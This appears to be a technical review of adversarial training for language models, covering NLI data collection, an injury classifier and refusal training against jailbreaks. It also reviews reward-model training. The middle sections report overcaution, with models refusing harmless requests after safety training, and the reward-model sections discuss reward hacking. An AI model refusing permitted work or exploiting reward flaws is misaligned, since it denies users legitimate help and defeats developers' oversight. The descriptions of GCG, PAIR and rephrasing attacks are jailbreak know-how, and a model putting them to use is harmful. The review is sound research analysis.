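In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected data in three rounds, each against a stronger model. As in SNLI and MNLI, the task was to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. A worker received a passage and a label, then wrote statements that fit the label until the model chose a different one or the worker ran out of attempts. Other workers checked each statement that had fooled the model.

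The first opponent was BERT-large. The later opponents were groups of RoBERTa models trained on the data collected so far. A randomly chosen member of the group answered each attempt, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single network. The three rounds produced about 163,000 training examples, including those the model answered correctly. The test sets contain only verified examples that fooled the model.

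| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| BERT, ordinary and adversarial | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 90.9% | 85.6% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary and adversarial | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |

BERT scored zero in round 1 because the test set consists of statements it had got wrong. Training on the adversarial data raised accuracy on all three adversarial test sets by about 17 to 57 points. RoBERTa still got fewer than half of the round 3 examples right, where guessing would get a third.

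Nie and colleagues concluded that adding adversarial data did not harm accuracy on SNLI and MNLI. RoBERTa's results fit that conclusion, since its changes are within chance. But BERT lost about one point on each of MNLI's two development sets, or roughly 200 more errors on nearly 20,000 items in total, which is 2.8 standard deviations. Training the weaker model to do better on adversarial examples seems to have reduced its ordinary accuracy somewhat, much as it did for small image networks.

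They also replaced part of the ordinary data with adversarial data, keeping the total number of examples the same. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 89.8% to 90.3% on one MNLI development set and fell from 89.7% to 89.6% on the other. On SNLI it fell from 92.5% to 92.3%. Nie and colleagues described this as an improvement on ordinary tests as well, but none of the three differences is much more than one standard deviation. The experiment shows that adversarial examples can replace some ordinary ones without measurably lowering accuracy, but not all of them, since RoBERTa trained only on the adversarial data reached 86.3% on MNLI and 83.5% on SNLI.

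Most of the improvement on harder test sets was in numerical reasoning, where RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6%. On a set with antonyms, it rose from 81.6% to 85.9%. On sets with negation, misspellings, misleading word overlap or irrelevant added text, it changed by at most 0.6 points. Numbers had been a common trick among the writers, appearing in 38% of the round 1 examples that Nie and colleagues analysed and 32% of those from round 2. The share fell to 10% in round 3, which suggests that the trick had become less effective.

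### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, asked what would happen if the collection continued for much longer. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages and collected 550 statements about them in each of twenty rounds. As in the randomised study, one group of workers saw no model. A second group worked against a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third against one retrained on the new data after each round. At least three other workers checked each label, whether or not the statement had fooled a model.

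The test set had 979 statements about the same ten passages. Researchers wrote them without using a model, so they are difficult but not adversarial. After each of the first four rounds, the ordinary data gave the highest accuracy. Accuracy then levelled off with ordinary data but kept improving with adversarial data. After twenty rounds, the model trained on data from the third group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the model trained on ordinary data, or roughly 50 more errors. The difference was significant at the 1% level by McNemar's test. People scored 93.2%.

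Results from the early rounds match those of the randomised study, which collected all its questions in a single round. Later rounds matter because workers earn a bonus for fooling the model, and if the model never changes, a worker can keep earning it with the same trick. Workers fooled the fixed model at a roughly constant rate throughout. Retraining makes a familiar trick less effective, so workers have to find another. They fooled the updated model less and less often, and their sentences became more complex from round to round.

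| Property of the statements | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words used | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different word pairs used | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other statement | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Labels guessed correctly without the passage | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

The last row shows how often a model can guess the label without seeing the passage. It guesses correctly 75.4% of the time on the ordinary data, because workers tend to phrase true and false statements differently. A model trained on such data may learn to rely on the phrasing instead of comparing the statement with the passage, just as BiDAF learned to spot fake answers. Adversarial collection discourages such phrasing, since a statement that gives away its label is unlikely to fool the model.

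Diversity also explains why models learn slowly from adversarial data at first. A few hundred examples that each illustrate a different difficulty contain little repetition for a model to learn from, while the same number of simple, similar examples quickly teach it the common cases. After that, more examples of those cases add little.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not test them separately. The updated model's data also had longer and more complex sentences, and any of these differences could have caused the gain. Some of the benefit may also be specific to the type of model the workers attacked. When Wallace and colleagues trained a different model, ALBERT, on the final datasets, it reached 83.1% with the ordinary data and 85.8% with the data from the updated model, a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations.

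After twenty rounds on the ten passages, all three models did only about as well on two test sets about other texts as the RoBERTa model they started from. The final models had around 700 training examples for each passage, far more than any realistic dataset could provide. Each adversarial example also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues considered them worth the price because a small number gave better results than many ordinary ones.

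### A filter for injuries in stories

Accuracy on a test set matters less when a single mistake could be very serious. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied a harmless stand-in for such a case in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model continues a story by one sentence, and a classifier must reject any continuation in which a character gets hurt. After a rejection, the language model writes another continuation.

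The classifier was a DeBERTa model with 304 million parameters, trained on 166,210 story excerpts that people had labelled. Ziegler and colleagues then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each one:

1. Contractors wrote stories with an injury that the classifier scored as very probably safe. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these stories, and Ziegler and colleagues kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. People labelled the results, which added 12,514 examples.
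3. Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. This added 4,904 examples.

The second and third rounds used automated tools, but people still assigned every label. At each stage, Ziegler and colleagues removed as many ordinary excerpts as they added adversarial ones, so extra data cannot explain the results. They also set a very strict threshold, rejecting any continuation that scored above roughly 0.002. The table compares the first classifier with the final one.

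| | Before the attacks | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless excerpts rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Minutes to fool it without the tool | 20 | 44 |
| Minutes to fool it with the tool | 13 | 26 |

The first two rows come from 100,033 ordinary excerpts. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that adversarial training did not affect ordinary performance, but with only two missed injuries, the test could not have detected even a large change. The final classifier would have had to miss about nine for the difference to reach two standard deviations, and even missing none would not have been a significant improvement. The final classifier also rejected fewer harmless excerpts. That drop is more than four standard deviations, but a slightly looser threshold for the final classifier could explain it.

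Much of the reliability came from the strict threshold. Rejecting a quarter of harmless continuations mattered little here because the language model could write another, and readers liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones. In most other uses, people would be much less willing to accept a filter that blocked a quarter of legitimate requests.

The final classifier was clearly harder to fool. Without the tool, contractors needed 2.2 times as long to find a failure (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). But a person could still find one in under an hour, and the attacks in this test were of the same kinds as those used in training. The contractors' later successes were often borderline cases, such as a story that only implied a past death. When Ziegler and colleagues attacked the classifier themselves with different strategies, they found failures involving direct injuries.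 As with the distracting sentences, the result depended on how closely the new attacks resembled the old ones.

### Generated attacks and current models

Ziegler and colleagues tried and failed to train a language model to write the attacks. Newer work relies more on generated text, partly because it can supply more variety. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that adversarial training of current language models generalises poorly because its datasets are small and fixed. Models trained this way can refuse a harmful request but answer it when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language, much as BiDAF failed when the distractor moved. The paper proposes drawing training prompts from a generative model that covers a wide range of phrasings.

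*Loyal Agents* (2026) describes adversarial reinforcement learning that teaches a language model to protect the interests of the person it acts for. The table shows the scores of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on four unrelated benchmarks of ordinary ability.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.86% | 92.57% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 57.80% | 60.40% |
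| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 10.00% | 13.33% |
| ROCStories (choosing a story's ending) | 61.57% | 63.92% |

The GSM8K gain is 49 fewer errors on 1,319 problems, or about three standard deviations. The gain on MATH-500 is 13 problems out of 500, which is well within chance variation, and the gain on AIME is one problem. All four scores come from one model and one training run. The only baseline is the model before this training, so the extra reinforcement learning could have raised the GSM8K score even without the adversarial part.

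## Chat models and reward models: adversarial training for safety and its effect on ordinary use

Adversarial training of chat models is mostly meant to make them refuse harmful requests, including ones worded to get around their safety training. Developers test ordinary performance mainly to see how much the training has reduced it. In the experiments below, published between 2024 and 2026, no adversarially trained chat model improved on an ordinary test by more than chance would explain. The losses are usually small on multiple-choice benchmarks but can be very large in conversation, where one model's win rate fell from 91% to 16%. Reward models, which score the answers of other models, are closer to the classifiers of 2013. Adversarial training raised one reward model's accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, which chance could also explain.

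### Training a model to refuse

An attack on a classifier usually succeeds if it produces any wrong label, but someone attacking a chat model wants a particular answer, such as instructions for something dangerous. The attack success rate is therefore the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The request doesn't have to stay close to an original wording, because the model should refuse however the attacker phrases it.

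Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, built a method called CAT on this idea. Each training example consists of a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer to it, and the refusal "Sorry, I can't do that." Training goes as follows:

1. Compute how the probability of the harmful answer changes as the embeddings of the request change.
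2. Move the embeddings in the direction that makes the harmful answer more probable, and repeat this ten times. No token's embedding may move further than a set fraction of an average embedding's length.
3. With the embeddings still perturbed, update the weights to make the refusal more probable and the harmful answer less probable.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, about seven for every harmful request, so that the model stays useful.

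With x for the harmful request and δ for the perturbation, the loss is

−½ log p(refusal | x + δ) + ½ log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary request).

The middle term can fall without limit as the harmful answer's probability approaches zero. In early experiments it tended to dominate training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cut-off beyond which this term has little effect on training.

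They also proposed CAPO, which trains without ordinary conversations. It takes the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's, and trains the model under attack to reach a fixed multiple of the original model's ratio on the unattacked request. With the setting used for Gemma, a small open model from Google, that multiple is e², or about 7.4. Going past the target raises the loss, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

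### Why not search over real text?

Many attacks append a string of tokens to the request. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 strings of 20 tokens, so an attack can try only a tiny share of them. GCG, a widely used attack of this kind, uses gradients to propose replacement tokens and then runs the model on hundreds of candidates at every step.

R2D2, an earlier method, ran a shortened version of GCG inside its training loop. Each update of an adversarial string took 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes, while a perturbation in CAT took 10 of each. On one processor, Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,568 seconds per weight update for R2D2 and 3.2 seconds for CAT. At those speeds, R2D2's 2,000 updates would take 36 days and CAT's 780 would take about 42 minutes.

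The saving is only useful if resistance to perturbed embeddings carries over to attacks that someone can type. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow could ignore this problem when they perturbed the embeddings of film reviews, because they only wanted a regulariser.

### More refusals, including of harmless requests

The table shows five open models before and after training. MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge, used 5,700 questions. In MT-Bench, a language model grades open-ended answers from 1 to 10. The next column gives the share of 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", that the model answered. The last two columns give the success rates of GCG and of PAIR, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

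| Model and method | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered (%) | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 38.9 → 38.3 | 5.8 → 4.6 | 100 → 100 | 70 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 38.9 → 37.5 | 5.8 → 4.6 | 100 → 100 | 70 → 17.5 | 27.5 → 12.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 69.4 → 67.3 | 8.1 → 7.4 | 97.5 → 65 | 25 → 5 | 40 → 40 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 69.4 → 67.2 | 8.1 → 7.5 | 97.5 → 90 | 25 → 0 | 40 → 0 |
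| Mistral 7B, CAT | 54.3 → 50.7 | 6.7 → 5.8 | 100 → 100 | 87.5 → 17.5 | 90 → 77.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 60.3 → 56.7 | 7.3 → 5.5 | 100 → 99 | 75 → 5 | 87.5 → 10 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 43.2 → 43.0 | 6.3 → 6.0 | 97.5 → 95 | 42.5 → 5 | 0 → 0 |

Each attack used 40 harmful requests, so a single request changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. Even so, most of the drops in GCG's success rate are far too large to be chance. Adversarial training in the embedding space did protect against text attacks, though PAIR still worked on most requests to Mistral.

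Ordinary performance nearly always fell. With two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, added to MMLU and MT-Bench, there are 28 comparisons between a trained model and its starting point. Only two show a rise, of 0.5 and 0.7 points, and both are under half a standard deviation. The MMLU losses for Mistral and Zephyr, 3.6 points each, are nearly four. (Errors are common on these tests, so the standard deviations here come from the binomial formula instead of the earlier shortcut for rare errors.)

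MMLU and ARC may also understate the loss. Developers usually run these tests without the chat template, the markers that format text as a conversation with a user. A model that refuses requests in conversation can still choose the right option on a benchmark. Zephyr trained with R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU but answered only 17 of the 40 harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?"

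The harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands, much as the reading-comprehension model BiDAF learned to ignore a paragraph's last sentence. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked the MMLU questions through the chat template, R2D2's model refused 308 of the 5,700 and Zephyr with CAT refused 217. The other models trained with CAT or CAPO refused at most 20, and the starting models refused none.

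### The same training without an attack

The largest gain on an ordinary test in this study came from a control run in which Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the CAPO loss but left the embeddings unperturbed. The table gives changes from the starting model in percentage points.

| Training of Gemma 2B | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPO loss, no attack | −0.1 | +9.4 | +10.7 | −2.5 |
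| CAPO, one attack step | −2.5 | −4.6 | −5.0 | −62.5 |
| CAPO, ten attack steps | −1.4 | −2.6 | −4.4 | −52.5 |

The gain on ARC-Challenge is about five standard deviations, but it turned into a loss when the attack was added. The attack was necessary for robustness, since without it GCG succeeded nearly as often as before. A single attack step worked about as well as ten, whereas in the 2016 ImageNet experiments one-step training failed against stronger attacks.

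But the attack may not cause all the damage, since fine-tuning on a few hundred refusals could be harmful enough by itself. In the control, the same training without an attack lowered Phi-3-Mini's MMLU score by 4.1 points and its ARC-Challenge score by 5.9, which is no better than the full method did. Gemma's gain is also hard to interpret, because ARC compares the probabilities of fixed answers, and a model could improve on it without giving better answers in conversation.

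Xhonneux and colleagues also trained seven Gemma models with different attack strengths and CAPO targets. The models ranged from strongly resistant but with no useful ability left to slightly more capable than the original but with weaker resistance, and none improved in both ability and resistance.

### Covering more ways of asking

The embedding attack in CAT searches only a small region around each training request. A translated or past-tense version of a request may lie well outside all of these regions, so the model may still answer it.

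Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), the method from *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, covers more phrasings by generating new requests with a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model can fill gaps anywhere in a text, so it can start from a harmful answer and generate requests that would lead to it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, DAT generates 1,000 requests and keeps the 16 that work best on the undefended model. It then runs a modified version of CAT on these requests, with a penalty for changing the model's output in ordinary conversations.

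The next table shows the share of 100 harmful requests for which at least one of five attacks succeeded. It also shows the share of requests the model answered in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

| Training | Any attack succeeded | MMLU | ARC-Easy | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 100% | 63.8% | 81.5% | 66.0% |
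| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 88% | 63.7% | 81.0% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, generated requests only | 88% | 64.4% | 82.3% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 36% | 63.9% | 81.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 100% | 78.9% | 86.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, CAT | 93% | 78.7% | 85.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DAT | 18% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 46.4% |

DAT barely changed Llama's benchmark scores, but the model answered 49 fewer of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, a difference of 4.5 standard deviations. Qwen's drop on XSTest was even larger, and its ARC-Easy score fell by 4.6 points, also more than four standard deviations. Llama resisted attacks much better with DAT than with CAT at the same refusal rate. Qwen also resisted attacks better with DAT, but it refused more requests and scored lower on benchmarks.

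The slight gains in the third row came from training on generated requests without perturbing embeddings. Each is about one standard deviation or less.

DAT's advantage over CAT depends heavily on one of the five attacks, which succeeded on 88% of requests to Llama trained with CAT and 32% with DAT. None of the other four attacks exceeded 13% against either model. Like DAT's training, the first attack generates requests with a diffusion model, so the DAT model had trained on requests in that style, although the harmful behaviours in the test came from a different collection. The main comparison doesn't include past-tense or translated requests, even though failures on such requests motivated DAT.

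The number and quality of the generated requests still mattered, so adding text that merely looks varied is not enough. When the number per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the diffusion attack's success rate fell from 54% to 22%, while the share of harmless requests answered stayed near 40%. When models were compared at an equal share of harmless requests answered, the one trained on the 16 most effective requests resisted this attack 78% of the time, compared with 39% for the one trained on the 16 least effective.

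### More weight on the hardest examples

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, left the attack alone and changed how training averages the losses. CAT gives every harmful request in a batch the same weight, so a few requests on which the model fails badly can disappear in the average. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average with

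τ log( average of exp(L/τ) ),

where L is the loss on each example and τ controls how strongly the hard examples count. Suppose a batch has losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. An ordinary average gives the last example 25% of the weight. With τ = 10 it gets 29%, and with τ = 1 it gets 71%. WARDEN either learns this setting along with the model or recalculates it for every batch, within a limit on how far the weights may depart from equal ones.

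In these results the attack success rate is an average over four kinds of attack, on 40 harmful requests.

| Model and method | Attack success (%) | MMLU (%) | Harmless requests answered, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, CAPO → with WARDEN, recalculated | 44.1 → 20.6 | 51.5 → 52.4 | 39 → 38 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO → with WARDEN, recalculated | 22.6 → 12.1 | 58.2 → 56.5 | 39 → 19 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT → with WARDEN, learned | 7.5 → 3.9 | 57.1 → 56.7 | 36 → 40 |
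| Llama 3 8B, CAT → with WARDEN, learned | 6.3 → 0 | 64.2 → 63.6 | 40 → 26 |

WARDEN halved the success rate of attacks on Mistral with almost no further harm to ordinary use. On Zephyr with CAPO, however, it made the model refuse more than half of the harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues discuss Llama 3's excessive refusals as the main exception to a good result, but they don't discuss Zephyr's, which were worse. A model that refuses so many requests will also look harder to attack, so part of the improvement on Zephyr may come from a general tendency to refuse.

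They also compare 28 adversarially trained models, some using WARDEN, with the four original models on three ordinary tests, MMLU and the two ARC sets. The trained model scored higher in 10 of the 84 comparisons, always by less than a point. In the table, adding WARDEN to CAPO reduced the drop in Mistral's MMLU score by 0.9 points, but the score was still 2 points below the original model's 54.4%.

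### Why can perturbed embeddings protect against text attacks?

Xhonneux and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The published p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was computed from only four models. Fu and Wang (2026) looked for a mathematical explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*.

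They studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. In their problem, the input holds N points with numerical labels that follow a linear rule, plus one unlabeled point whose label the model must predict. The model is a simplified transformer with a single linear attention layer. It first multiplies each point by an embedding matrix, as a language model turns tokens into embeddings.

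During training, an attacker may move the embedding of each example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker may instead move the last M original points by up to ρ each, which stands in for the string added to a harmful request. Fu and Wang proved that the error under the second attack is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

plus a constant. The σ values are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε in training lowers this limit on the error. Some transfer is plausible in this setting, because any change to an original point also produces a change in its embedding. If the matrix stretches nothing by more than a factor of 2, a model that tolerates embedding changes of length 1 also tolerates input changes of length 0.5.

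The proof covers a setting very different from a chat model. It assumes continuous inputs, whereas tokens are discrete, and its model predicts a number, not whether a request is harmful. It also assumes a simplified training loss and a special choice of initial weights. It gives only an upper bound on the error, including a constant term that does not shrink, so it can't show that the actual error falls as ε grows. It doesn't cover accuracy without an attack.

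Fu and Wang used the formula to modify CAT. With ε = 1 and an embedding matrix that has two singular values, the fraction is 82/2 = 41 if the values are 1 and 3, but 32/17, or about 1.9, if both are 2. They therefore added a penalty on differences between the singular values, and called the method ER-CAT.

### The loss in open conversation

Fu and Wang tested ER-CAT on six models and measured ordinary performance with AlpacaEval, the set of requests also used to evaluate NEFTune. Here a Llama model compared the answers with those of an older OpenAI model, with a correction for length. Each table cell gives the results for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT, in that order.

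| Model | Win rate (%) | GCG success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 |

CAT lowered every model's win rate, by between 14 and 75 points. These losses are far larger than any on MMLU or ARC in the other studies. The win rate does not separate refusals from poor answers, so either could explain the drop. Different training settings might also have done less damage, since CAT-trained Mistral lost only about one point out of ten on MT-Bench in 2024.

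Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT balances safety and usefulness better, but the evidence is mixed. ER-CAT recovered much of the lost quality for Vicuna and some for Mistral, but its win rate was lower than CAT's on the other four models, including by 16 points on Llama 3.1.

Even the gains on Vicuna and Mistral may not come from the new penalty. The adversarial loss had a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT. Putting a fifth as much weight on refusing would probably preserve more ordinary ability, whatever happened to the embedding matrix. Varying the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1.0 produced no clear trend in either measure. A fair test would compare both methods at the same adversarial weight.

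### Attacking a reward model

A reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a score. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. The loss is −log σ(R_w − R_l), where R_w and R_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers and σ turns their difference into a probability. If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The reward model thus classifies pairs, and its clean accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks as people did.

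Developers then train a chat model to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model has flaws, the chat model may learn to exploit them instead of giving better answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. Normal use therefore exposes a reward model to something like the attacks that contractors made on the injury filter of Ziegler and colleagues.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, made this adversary deliberately. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate language model to write answers that the target reward model likes and a second reward model strongly dislikes. If the target's score is above the average for ordinary answers to the same request, the attacker's reward is

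R₁ − λR₂,

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score, and λ is between 8 and 12. Suppose λ = 10. A good answer that scores 1.5 with both models earns the attacker 1.5 − 15 = −13.5. A bad answer that scores 1.5 with the target and −1 with the other earns 1.5 + 10 = 11.5. If the target's score is not above average, the attacker gets a large penalty.

Adv-RM's attacks exposed weaknesses in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the request, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. Adv-RM generates new answers, whereas the 2013 proposal slightly altered existing examples. TextFooler, which also makes small alterations, was much less successful.

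### Labels without people

For training, Bukharin and colleagues kept only adversarial answers on which the two reward models' disagreement was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. They paired each with an ordinary answer that scored above average, and labelled the ordinary one "preferred" and the adversarial one "rejected". They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the human-labelled data, trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it, and repeated the process. After two rounds the attack no longer worked.

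Nobody checks these labels individually, so their accuracy depends on the second reward model. In a simulation that used a large reward model in place of human judgement, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation for adversarial answers (−0.70). This supports using only the extreme cases. The method misses a bad answer if both reward models overrate it.

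Human judges also compared some of the adversarial answers with ordinary ones, and agreed that the adversarial answer was worse in 100% of cases for one of the three leading reward models, 83% for another and 79% for the third. If the training pairs were similar, up to about a fifth could have labels that were wrong or made no real difference.

### Accuracy and the model trained on the scores

RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better answer in each pair higher, using pairs from four categories. The table compares ordinary training with Adv-RM for a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B.

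| Category | Ordinary training | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 61.2% | 64.0% |
| Safety | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| Reasoning | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Average | 83.3% | 84.0% |

The average rose by 0.7 points, which is about 0.7 standard deviations. The largest gain, on hard chat, was 13 more correct pairs out of 456, or 0.9 standard deviations. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each reward model to keep, so RewardBench was not a fresh test set. At most, the table supports the claim that adversarial training did no measurable harm to ordinary accuracy.

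The benefit was clearer when they trained chat models on the scores. A chat model trained with the ordinary reward model soon stopped improving and began to get worse, while one trained with Adv-RM stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many training steps. In the simulation, the best quality reached with Adv-RM was only slightly higher than with ordinary training, so most of the benefit came from delaying reward hacking, and a developer who could tell exactly when to stop training would gain little.

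The experiment also tested RRM, which is close to a noise control because it adds pairs in which the rejected answer is a random one written for a different request. RRM performed well, but training with Adv-RM was still more stable, which suggests that choosing the bad answers adversarially helped. RRM needs no attack, while two rounds of Adv-RM tripled the total computation, from 224 to 672 processor-hours. Using many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final chat model worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them.
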